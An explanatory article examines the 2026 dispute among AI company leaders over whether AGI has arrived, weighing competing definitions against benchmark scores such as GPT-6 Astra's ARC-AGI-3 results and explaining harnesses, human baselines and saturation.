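# Is AGI near? The dispute among AI company leaders and the use of benchmark scores in it

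## The dispute and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work. Several AI companies say it is their goal, and their leaders disagree publicly about how close it is. On Thursday 3 September 2026, OpenAI, one of those companies, released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". The following Monday, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". Brockman had cited Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) made up of unfamiliar, wordless games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which wrote the benchmark and ran the test, saw meaningful progress in the result but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Information Age reported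 these statements together in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

### Three questions that get mixed

People on opposite sides of this argument are often answering different questions. Some are asking whether AGI has arrived, others when it will come, and others whether it is a useful milestone.

Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, though he left users to judge whether Astra qualifies. Seven months before Astra, four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that AGI was already here, as Erika Johnson reported for the university. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, disagrees, writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Much of this dispute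 is about what "AGI" means. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, pointed out that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

The question of when AGI will arrive only makes sense to someone who thinks it is not here yet. According to Kanchwala in *'It's Soon'*, Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, a narrower range than he used to give. A forecast like his requires a trend and some idea of what would count as AGI, while one high score might be relevant to whether AGI has already arrived.

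Others argue that reaching AGI would not be a meaningful milestone. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in May 2025. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt that it had worked and it changed the world at once. They argue that AGI will have neither property, because no particular level of ability has special significance, and economic effects will depend on products, training, new laws and reorganised workplaces, which took decades for electricity and computing. They conclude that a company's declaration that it has built AGI would give businesses and governments nothing to act on. They concede that AI could bring sudden changes if it came to improve itself without limit, but they reply that definitions of AGI do not capture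 that event, so it needs its own warning system.

Headlines tend to hide how people combine these answers. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it "isn't crazy" to call o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, AGI, but they did not think anything followed from doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" shortly before Brockman, the company's president, welcomed reporters to the AGI era. When a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes this exchange from the trade site The New Stack.

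### How a benchmark works

OpenAI begins its case with benchmark scores. The opening of its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems; 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3; and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

Suppose a team wants to know how well AI systems plan train journeys. It writes 120 tasks, each with a page of timetable and a request, such as reaching a certain town before noon with at most one change. A model gets one point for a route that exists and arrives as early as possible, and nothing for any other answer. Its score is the percentage of the 120 points it earns.

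The team that builds a benchmark chooses its scoring rule, and that choice can change the scores a lot even when the answers stay the same. If the team gave half a point for a valid but slower route, every model would look better. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a strict rule, which divides a human move count for each level by the number of moves the player needs to finish it, then squares the result. A system that takes 20 moves where the human figure is 10 therefore gets a quarter of the credit, while a plain ratio would give it half.

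Suppose a model scores 90% on the train benchmark. To judge whether that is impressive, the team also needs a human baseline, which is the score people get on the same tasks. According to the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a baseline also helps expose tasks that nobody can solve, and it should come from people with expertise in the work. The choice of people matters because the model would beat fifty passers-by who average 85% but not travel agents who average 98%.

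ARC Prize tested its games on members of the general public. Ten people tried each game, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them finished it. The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games because some people solved each one, but a typical person who tried them all would not necessarily score 100%.

The team then publishes 20 of its tasks so that developers can see the format, and keeps the other 100 private as a held-out set. It keeps these private because AI companies train models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, and a model trained on the answers can repeat them without planning anything. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones. The foundation uses 55 of the private games to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks, and keeps the other 55 under tighter security for its prize competition.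 To show how little a score on the public games proves, it released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying recorded human moves.

Keeping test tasks secret does not stop developers from training for them if they closely resemble the public ones. A developer could generate a million imitation timetables, train a model on them, and raise its score on the held-out set without seeing it. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether by accident or on purpose. It therefore made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 harder than the public ones and different in kind.

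### From model to agent

A language model by itself takes in text and produces more text. That is enough for the train benchmark as described so far, because the text includes the timetable and the task requires only a single reply. Many recent benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3, test agents, which take many steps and respond to what happens along the way.

Developers turn a model into an agent by wrapping it in software that runs a loop. The model writes a command, for example to open a web page, and the software carries it out and returns the result to the model as new input. This repeats until the job is done or the budget runs out. In an agent version of the train benchmark, the agent would get a booking website and some money instead of a timetable on the page, and it would have to search, compare, fill in the form and pay.

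Agents are also harder to grade. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that reports a flight as booked, where the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Small error rates also add up over a long job. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 50-step job only about 60% of the time, assuming that one mistake ruins the job and errors are independent. Results also vary between attempts, so the score depends on how attempts are counted. For Anthropic's example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of its tries, two very different figures are both accurate: it has about a 42% chance of succeeding on all three of three tries, and about a 98% chance of succeeding on at least one.

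The harness is the software around the model. It determines which tools the model has, what information it keeps from one step to the next, and what happens when the record of a long job exceeds the amount of text the model can take in at once. On the train benchmark, a harness that kept a list of ruled-out routes would save the model from searching for them again, which would raise the score without any change to the model. An agent's score therefore measures the model and the harness together, as Anthropic notes. The choice of harness can have a very large effect. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reported that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

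### Saturation

A benchmark becomes saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Suppose that after a year the five best models score between 95% and 97% on the 100 held-out train tasks. The gap between first and fifth is two tasks, which luck could easily produce, and a perfect score would be only three tasks higher than the best model's.

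Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this idea into a measurement. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap, which measures how much it would vary by chance. They call the result R and define a saturation index as exp(−R²), which is near 1 when the top models score about the same and near 0 when their scores are far apart. In calculating the standard error, they replace the number of tasks with its square root, because otherwise a few enormous benchmarks would seem to separate models on tiny differences. On the train benchmark, scores of 97% and 95% give an index of about 0.95, which they would class as very high saturation. A year earlier, with the best model at 90% and the fifth at 60%, the index would have been about 0.07. Of the 60 real benchmarks they examined, 29 showed saturation.

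Their definition leaves out human performance, for good reason. In that earlier year the best model scored 90% and the passers-by scored 85%, yet the benchmark still separated that model easily from its rivals. Models can also score well below people and be hard to tell apart. Five models might all stick at 40%, for example, because none of them can handle a timetable that runs over two pages. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and a new kind of model may end it.

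Executives use "saturated" more loosely. On the day of Astra's release, Brockman posted that ARC-AGI-3 "is now saturated", meaning that his model had got almost everything right. The test was not saturated in Akhtar and colleagues' sense, since the next-best model in OpenAI's own table, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 30.2%. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, is a clearer case of saturation, as six models from three companies in the same table scored between 92% and 96%. If a saturated test is sound, Akhtar and colleagues are willing to call its task solved. The argument about AGI is over how much else a system can do once it has solved the task.

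### Labs and platforms

The executives in this dispute run different kinds of companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are labs, whose main business is building the most capable models they can. Nvidia and Microsoft are platforms, which sell the chips, cloud computing and software that people use to run and access models. Google is both, because its DeepMind division builds the Gemini models and the company also rents out computing power.

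Labs and platforms need each other. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026). The company sells access to the model directly and through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. An earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft attached contractual consequences to the arrival of AGI, though Brockman says the term no longer has that role.

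Dividing the dispute into AI labs that believe in AGI and platform companies that doubt it may be too simple. Brockman fits the description of the labs, and the usual example of a doubter from a platform company is Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Nadella that models might one day learn every job in the economy and pool what they learn, so that most of the value would go to whichever company had the leading model. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, interpreted his reply as disbelief, though it called the signal "subtle".

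The slogan is roughly right, but it fails for some of the best-known people in the dispute. Huang runs the most prominent platform company, and in September he declared that AGI had arrived for the second time in 2026. The first time, he cited the popularity of AI agents, as TechSpot recalled in *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. (GPUs are the chips that train and run AI models.) Altman runs a lab and belittles the term. Hassabis, whose employer is both a lab and a platform, believes AGI is two or three years away.

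## What the parties mean by AGI

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman tied his claim about Astra to a definition, a test or a threshold. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said OpenAI once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He added that people have their own definitions and that the idea is "almost this blurry thing".

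Each definition is clearer on its own. Five matter in this dispute, and a model can meet one but not another.

### Breadth and level

Musser distinguishes how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any person but does nothing else, so it is very good and has almost no generality. The first large language models, which learned to predict the next word in a text, were barely articulate but would attempt almost anything a user could put into words.

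A definition of AGI based only on level of performance would include a calculator, and one based only on generality would include an early chatbot. Most people who define AGI therefore require a minimum of both, but they choose different minimums.

Early definitions placed AGI near the level of an ordinary person. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, trace the term to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that could replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the researcher Ben Goertzel popularised it among computer scientists from 2001, using it to mean a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. Goertzel and other pioneers expected machines to far exceed that level, and Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "arbitrary". Blaise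 Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence or consciousness.

### Generality alone

Agüera y Arcas thinks generality is the main criterion for AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), he and Norvig argued that ChatGPT and its rivals already qualified.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig start by contrasting language models with narrow systems. IBM's Deep Blue played only chess. Later programs learned several tasks, but only ones their engineers had foreseen and collected data for. Language models could cover any topic that people had written about online, do jobs from summarising to customer support, and translate between languages without having seen an example translation. Users could also teach them a new task in the prompt by describing it or giving a few examples, which researchers call in-context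 learning. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give most weight to in-context learning because it lets a model do things its designers never thought of.

In "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here", Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig admitted that the models of 2023 invented court cases and got simple sums wrong. But they compared those models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that historians recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though every modern computer is faster and more reliable. They count a model as AGI if it is competent at "pretty much any information task that can be done by humans", as long as the task can be posed and answered in words and the result can be measured.

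Musser questions relying so much on language, since it is a separate faculty in humans. People with brain damage can lose their speech and still do maths, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no clean division between language and reasoning. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it also gains a much broader capacity.

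The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2023) rejected the essay about a week after it appeared. *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* placed it in a line of premature announcements going back to the 1960s. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had expected resistance and sorted criticisms into two kinds. Prescriptive critics say that a real AGI must be built in a certain way, whatever tests it passes. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject this because a good enough test should be sufficient. Empirical critics say that a certain method will never produce AGI, and a system built with that method that passes the test proves them wrong.

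Morris and colleagues raise a different objection. They accept that generality is crucial and do not care how developers build the system, but they also require performance. A model that will try any maths problem but often gets the answer wrong does not meet their standard.

If generality is enough, the best models of late 2026 are AGI, and so was ChatGPT in 2023. Brockman told reporters that people would look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to Astra, as Information Age reported. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition does not support that date, because it puts AGI at least three years earlier.

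### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, proposed a grid that classifies AI systems by both generality and performance. Generality is either narrow or general. Performance has six levels, starting with Level 0, "No AI". An Emerging system matches or slightly beats an unskilled person, and a Competent one performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults. The Expert level begins at the 90th percentile and the Exceptional level at the 99th, while a Superhuman system beats everyone.

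A system's percentile is measured against people who have the skill in question, so a system that writes English is compared only with fluent, literate adults. To qualify for a level as a general system, it must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks. These must include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, while physical tasks are optional. The system must be capable of the work but need not be deployed, since laws or public opinion might keep a capable system out of use.

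In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right. That made the chatbots Emerging AGI overall. They rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as Superhuman but narrow. They put calculator software at Level 0 even though it beats everyone at arithmetic, so they must have based that placement on a judgement about what counts as AI rather than on performance.

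Morris and colleagues also placed other people's definitions on their grid. They put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's at Emerging and Legg's early definition at Competent. They put the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires systems to outperform humans at most valuable work, at Exceptional. The last placement is debatable because the charter does not specify which humans. If it means typical workers, the definition is closer to Competent.

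Astra is harder to place because Morris and colleagues deliberately supplied no benchmark. They wanted one to which testers keep adding tasks, and they expected the pass mark to be very high but below 100%, since no person can do everything either. Astra is far above the 2023 chatbots in mathematics, where it solved nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems. It may well be Competent AGI, but showing that would require a broad set of tasks and skilled adults' scores on each.

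### The full range of human cognition

Google DeepMind's leaders now use a much more demanding definition of AGI than Legg's from 2001, which covered what people can typically do. In September 2026 the company launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI, with Legg, Hassabis and James Manyika of Google as directors. Their launch essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*.

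Even this wording could mean what any healthy brain can do, or it could include what the best brains have done. Kanchwala reported that Hassabis has described AGI more loosely, as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. But Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein test" for AGI, which suggests the second meaning.

The directors do not think today's systems meet their definition. They write that these systems still fail at some basic tasks, though they expect the gaps to close soon. *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind* (2026) reports that they also concede the technology lacks consistency and creativity. Legg told the *Financial Times* that it was premature to declare AGI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, made the same point to *Information Age*, saying he was confident there were "trivial things that an eight-year-old can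 do that Astra fails at".

One confirmed failure of that kind is enough to show that a system is not AGI in this sense. This makes the definition easy to apply for now, but it may become too strict. A future system might outperform people at nearly everything that matters and still not count as AGI because it fails at a puzzle a child could solve.

Another question is what counts as one system. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), an essay for the same institute, suggests that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. This matters for how to judge OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says that an internal model more capable than Astra produced its proof, and that it then used Astra to formalise and verify the result. AGI Society warns against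 crediting Astra with the combined work of several systems, but someone who thinks of AGI as a society of agents could reasonably count them together.

### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Under this definition, the systems must work largely without supervision and do better than people at more than half of the work that has economic value.

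Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, objects to the last requirement. She told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. In her view, the definition also favours productivity over care, ethical judgement and other things people value, and she asks why economic value should set the threshold for intelligence at all.

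A system that beats people at all desk work but can do no physical work would meet the charter's definition where desk work earns 60% of all wages, but not where it earns 40%. A large pay rise for nurses and builders could end its status as AGI even if the software stayed the same. That is odd for a definition of intelligence, but less odd for a measure of how far machines can replace paid labour. Anyone who wants such a measure can choose a country, a year and a way of weighting jobs. Morris and colleagues also see economic value as a potential yardstick, though they doubt that it captures abilities such as artistic creativity.

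They also worry that economic value seems to require deployment. A system might be able to do a job that the law reserves for people. The charter avoids this problem if "outperform" refers to what a system could do if given the work. Satya Nadella's preferred criterion, a large rise in economic growth, does not avoid it, because a system that nobody uses adds nothing to growth.

OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* gives a second definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This wording drops the reference to the economy and replaces it with nothing measurable. Johnson asks which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools. OpenAI may also have less need for a definition now. Sam Altman has dismissed the term, and the principles he published in 2026 give AGI less weight than the charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

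The available scores do not show that Astra meets the charter's definition. AGI Society lists OpenAI's own figures for several tests of practical computer work: 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These are percentages of the available marks, and they cannot show whether Astra is better than people who do such work for a living without scores from those people. But they show that Astra often fails when it works alone, which counts against "highly autonomous". If "work" includes cooking, building and nursing, a model that only operates a computer is much further from meeting the definition.

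### Learning a skill as efficiently as a person

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The idea comes from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation.

Chollet's argument started from a disappointment in computer chess. In the 1970s, many researchers believed that a machine would need planning, learning and most of the rest of human thought to beat the world champion. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 without them, and what its makers learned was useful only for similar board games. Chollet argued that people's use of general abilities to play chess does not mean a machine needs them.

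He concluded that developers can give a program skill without intelligence, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. His extreme example is a program that stores situations from a video game along with a good move for each. In a new situation, it finds the closest stored one and makes the same move. With unlimited recordings it could master any video game, but it could do nothing else. OpenAI's Dota 2 program, Five, beat top human players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found strategies that reliably defeated it.

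Chollet therefore defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", adjusted for what a system knows before it starts (priors), how much practice it gets (experience) and, roughly, how far the situations it must handle differ from those it has practised on (generalisation difficulty). If two systems start with the same knowledge, get the same practice and face the same unfamiliar tasks, the one that becomes more skilled is more intelligent by this definition.

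In his formal version, an intelligent system produces a "skill program", which responds to the task and receives a score. The score measures the program's skill, while intelligence is a property of the system that produced it. By the same reasoning, when an engineer writes software to solve an IQ test, the intelligence shown is the engineer's, not the software's.

Chollet did not think any mind is absolutely general. People, for example, are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one. He treated generality as a matter of degree over a chosen range of tasks, and he recommended the human range because it is the only one researchers know how to assess. ARC Prize makes AGI a yes-or-no question by requiring a system to cover the whole human range as efficiently as humans do.

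He also said that he was not offering the "one true" definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) takes up that point in a dialogue. One speaker doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence is just efficient learning, but grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. The doubt seems fair, since a retired judge who is now slow to learn new skills may still reason very well about the law.

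Astra has met part of ARC Prize's definition. With its best-scoring harness, it used fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, and about half as many on average. But the games cover a small part of "any skill", since they have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with ARC Prize's standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%.

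Counting moves leaves out whatever the player learned before the game. Chollet wanted tests to allow for this, and the games try to by relying only on knowledge that people seem to be born with, such as the idea that objects persist. The games do not measure how much training Astra needed before it could learn a new game so quickly. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks the amount of training matters. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet, and that it would be more compact than a person and learn better from far less reading.

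Morris and colleagues would probably set Bach's point aside, since they want to judge what a system can do, regardless of how it learned to do it. But the amount a system has to read before it can do something can be measured, and Chollet includes it in his definition of intelligence. Astra therefore does worse by that definition than its move counts suggest, though nobody has worked out by how much.

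### Learning on the job

Learning efficiently during a game is different from learning that lasts. Ben Thompson, who interviewed Brockman for Stratechery, said that his own idea of AGI has to do with learning. A language model has already learned, but he questioned whether it goes on learning. He thought that agents had become so useful because they could write things down, and he asked whether that was the end state or whether AGI would need a model that learns continuously.

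A model stores what it learned in training as billions of numbers called weights, which do not change in ordinary use. Suppose a colleague tells an AI assistant in a railway ticket office on Monday that the 9:14 never waits for the connecting bus. If the assistant has no memory beyond that conversation, on Tuesday it will sell someone a ticket that relies on the train waiting. If it keeps notes, it can read the warning the next day. If it could learn continually in the sense Thompson had in mind, the conversation would change the model itself, so it would not need notes to remember the warning.

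Brockman replied that the choice between these methods is a detail. He cares whether the system behaves like something that can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs, which it might do through notes on a scratchpad, changed weights or something else. He added that scratchpads had gone further than seemed "almost reasonable", and that two years earlier people would have said models needed to take in far more text at once.

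ARC Prize's results partly support him. The standard harness lets Astra carry forward notes it chooses, and Astra filled them with a compact shorthand for positions, rules and plans. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Neither harness retrains the model, yet Astra solved almost everything with the fuller memory, so a model can learn a new game without changing its weights. But with visible notes alone, Astra earned less than two-thirds of the marks, so the notes worked much less well than the fuller memory.

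A game is also much shorter than a job. After a year in the ticket office, the assistant might have thousands of notes, and it would have to find the right one while a customer waited. Some of what an experienced clerk knows, such as how to spot a passenger who is about to miss a train but is too embarrassed to say so, may be hard to write down. Brockman argues that if some method solves these problems, nobody should refuse to call the system AGI because of the method. His argument does not depend on that method being notes.

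Goertzel is less impressed with what current methods have produced. He told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. He also criticizes how current models learn. These objections are about what the system can do, so Brockman cannot answer them by calling the mechanism a detail.

Most of the definitions leave some room for this disagreement. Morris and colleagues require a general system to be able to learn new skills, because nobody can prepare it in advance for every possible use, but they do not say how long the learning must last. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig considered learning within a single prompt enough. The charter does not mention learning, though a system that could not learn how an employer does things would struggle to outperform the staff.

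### One model, several verdicts

The table applies the definitions to the 2023 version of ChatGPT and to Astra. For Morris and colleagues' scheme, it uses the Competent level, which they thought best matched most earlier ideas of AGI.

| Definition of AGI | ChatGPT, 2023 | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Main reason for the verdict on Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality alone | Yes | Yes | It attempts an open-ended range of tasks |
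| Competent at most cognitive tasks | No | Possibly | No broad comparison with skilled adults |
| All human cognitive capabilities | No | No | Current systems still fail some basic tasks |
| Outperforms humans at most valuable work | No | Not shown | Many failures on practical tests, and no scores from workers |
| Learns any human skill as efficiently | No | Not shown | Strong results on games, little evidence beyond them |

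Someone who says AGI has arrived and someone who says it has not can therefore both be right about Astra. A person can also switch definitions without noticing. Brockman cited a score on ARC-AGI-3, which is relevant to the definition in the last row, but his company's charter uses the definition in the row above it.

### How much of the dispute is verbal

If everyone stopped using the term "AGI" and only described what current systems can do, Agüera y Arcas and Legg would have little left to argue about. In 2023 Agüera y Arcas himself listed the flaws of language models, and a paper Legg co-wrote that year included Agüera y Arcas's definition in its grid as "Emerging AGI". The four San Diego academics who announced in 2026 that AGI was here may not disagree with Legg about much either, as long as they too accept that the gaps he describes exist.

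Johnson does not think Astra has achieved AGI, because there is no stable definition or measurement to judge it by. She calls this "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". She is right about the word as people generally use it, but her conclusion is too strong for some individual definitions. If AGI requires the full range of human cognition, a single basic failure is enough to show that Astra lacks it. Her conclusion fits the charter's definition better, because nobody has agreed on how to count the work it refers to.

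Even if the parties agreed on a definition, they would still dispute some facts. Walsh's wager is about one of them, and anyone with access to Astra can try to settle it with the help of an eight-year-old. Goertzel's remark about creativity is about another. The Navier–Stokes proof cannot settle that one, because the remark is about Astra and OpenAI credits the proof to a different model.

The disagreement between Brockman and his critics over learning is also partly factual. Thompson's condition will look unnecessary if an assistant with fixed weights and good notes improves as much over a year in the ticket office as a new clerk does. If the assistant is still making the same mistakes at the end of the year as in its first month, it will be much harder to defend calling the memory mechanism a detail.

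## What lab and platform executives have claimed, and what they stand to gain

Several executives in this dispute have changed their answers since the start of 2025, some more than once. Critics often attribute both the answers and the changes to what each company sells.

### Brockman and Huang: AGI is here

In April 2026, Kantrowitz asked Brockman in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* whether he agreed with Huang, who had recently said that AGI was already here. Brockman replied that he was "basically like 70-80% there". He called current models "very jagged" because they were far better than people at writing code but still struggled with some very basic tasks. He expected AGI "within the next couple of years". He thought it would still be uneven, but that even its weak spots would be good enough for almost any intellectual task people do on a computer.

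At the Astra briefing five months later, he told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Astra's main new ability is to operate ordinary software as a person does, without a special connector for each program. Brockman told Stratechery that computer use had "really crossed the threshold for me", and Fortune (2026) reported that he thought it could mark the start of the AGI era. So he seems to have kept the standard he described in April and decided that Astra met it. That decision looks generous, given how often Astra failed at practical computer work in OpenAI's own results.

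In the Stratechery interview, recorded before the announcement, he made the weaker claim that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". This is a forecast about public opinion, and it could fail even if models keep improving quickly, because people with the stricter definitions might not relax them.

Huang's post of 6 September, which Kanchwala reproduced in full in *'AGI Has Arrived'*, is five short sentences long. Huang opens with the Nvidia hardware that trained Astra and ends by saying that another 400,000 GPUs are about to come online. His only support for "AGI has arrived" is the pace of progress "from ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years" (o1 was OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering). He had already said in the spring that AGI was here, and if he was right then, it could not have arrived with Astra. He was Nvidia's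 chief executive both times. Nvidia announced in November that he had resigned with immediate effect.

### Hassabis and Amodei: AGI is close

In March 2025 Hassabis told reporters that AGI was five to ten years away. Early in 2026 he said three to five years, and by October two to three. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said. Kanchwala took the last two figures from a *Wall Street Journal* profile and noted that other outlets quote longer ranges from early 2026, so the three-to-five-year figure is uncertain.

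Converted to dates, Hassabis's forecasts for AGI were 2030 to 2035, then about 2029 to 2031, then late 2028 to late 2029. In the nineteen months between the first forecast and the last, the end of his range moved almost five and a half years earlier, whereas some forecasters always put AGI the same number of years away.

Hassabis's repeated revisions in the same direction are a little odd, because a forecaster who expects next year's evidence to shorten the forecast should shorten it now. Either progress kept surprising him, or he had been more cautious in public than in private.

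He also sets a high bar for AGI. To pass his "Einstein test", a system trained only on what people knew up to 1911 would have to work out general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. Brockman says that AI has already passed a much lower bar, so the two men could agree about everything Astra can and cannot do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

Fortune (2025) noted in August that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI. At Davos in January 2025 he spoke instead of AI that is "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks", and expected it within two to three years, according to a report that Kanchwala cites. That means between January 2027 and January 2028, so it is too early to judge his forecast. Fortune (2025) also quoted him in March as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026". He would not be proved wrong if 2026 ended without AGI, because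 he said only that it was possible.

Amodei's range of dates starts and ends about two years earlier than Hassabis's, but he allows for exceptions with the word "almost", while Hassabis requires the full range of human cognition. A system that still failed at a few things most people find easy could meet Amodei's standard in 2027 but fall short of Hassabis's until 2029.

### Altman: near, and not very important

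Altman's statements about AGI vary so much that people on every side of the dispute can quote him. Late in 2024 he guessed that it would arrive sooner than most people think and "matter much less" (Heath, *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*). In January 2025 he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". By August he thought AGI was "not a super useful term" (Sun, 2025, *OpenAI CEO Says 'AGI' Term Losing Relevance*). The next month he expected AI to surpass human intelligence by 2030 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*). Later he suggested on a podcast that AGI might already have "whooshed by", as Windows Central put it.

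In February 2026, *Forbes* published a profile in which Sam Altman said "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days after saying so, he told the magazine that he had meant "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". He added that real AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", but not a big one. *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* quotes the whole exchange. In September, on the Sources podcast, he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

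Altman's September remark was less of a reversal than it sounded, because he had been saying since 2024 that the moment of reaching AGI would matter little. His statements about how near AGI is are harder to reconcile, since a company that knows how to build it would not usually need a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs first. He may have meant in January 2025 that the general direction of research was clear, or that AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" was a less demanding standard than the one he had in mind a year later. Either way, the claim to know how to build AGI was weaker than it seemed.

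### Nadella: from "benchmark hacking" to "AGI-pilled"

In his February 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Nadella said, "us self-claiming some AGI milestone, that's just nonsensical benchmark hacking to me". He wanted to judge AI by its effect on economic growth instead.

In 2026 Nadella talked more about who would control the technology. In June he warned that dominant AI models could "hollow out entire industries" and compared the moment to the early years of globalisation (Moore, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns AI dominance could 'hollow out entire industries'*). *Microsoft CEO warns AI's future can't be monopolized* (Okemwa, 2026) covered a similar warning nine days later. In September he complained that the industry was "way too self-obsessed" and said ordinary people wanted to see benefits (Endicott, 2026, *Microsoft's CEO admits the AI industry is self-obsessed*).

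Then in November, at a discussion with reporters after a Microsoft conference, he called himself "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026) includes a long extract from The Verge's report of the event. He immediately qualified the statement, saying he was AGI-pilled "in the sense that at an economy level", people have to ask how to organise politics and the economy around AGI.

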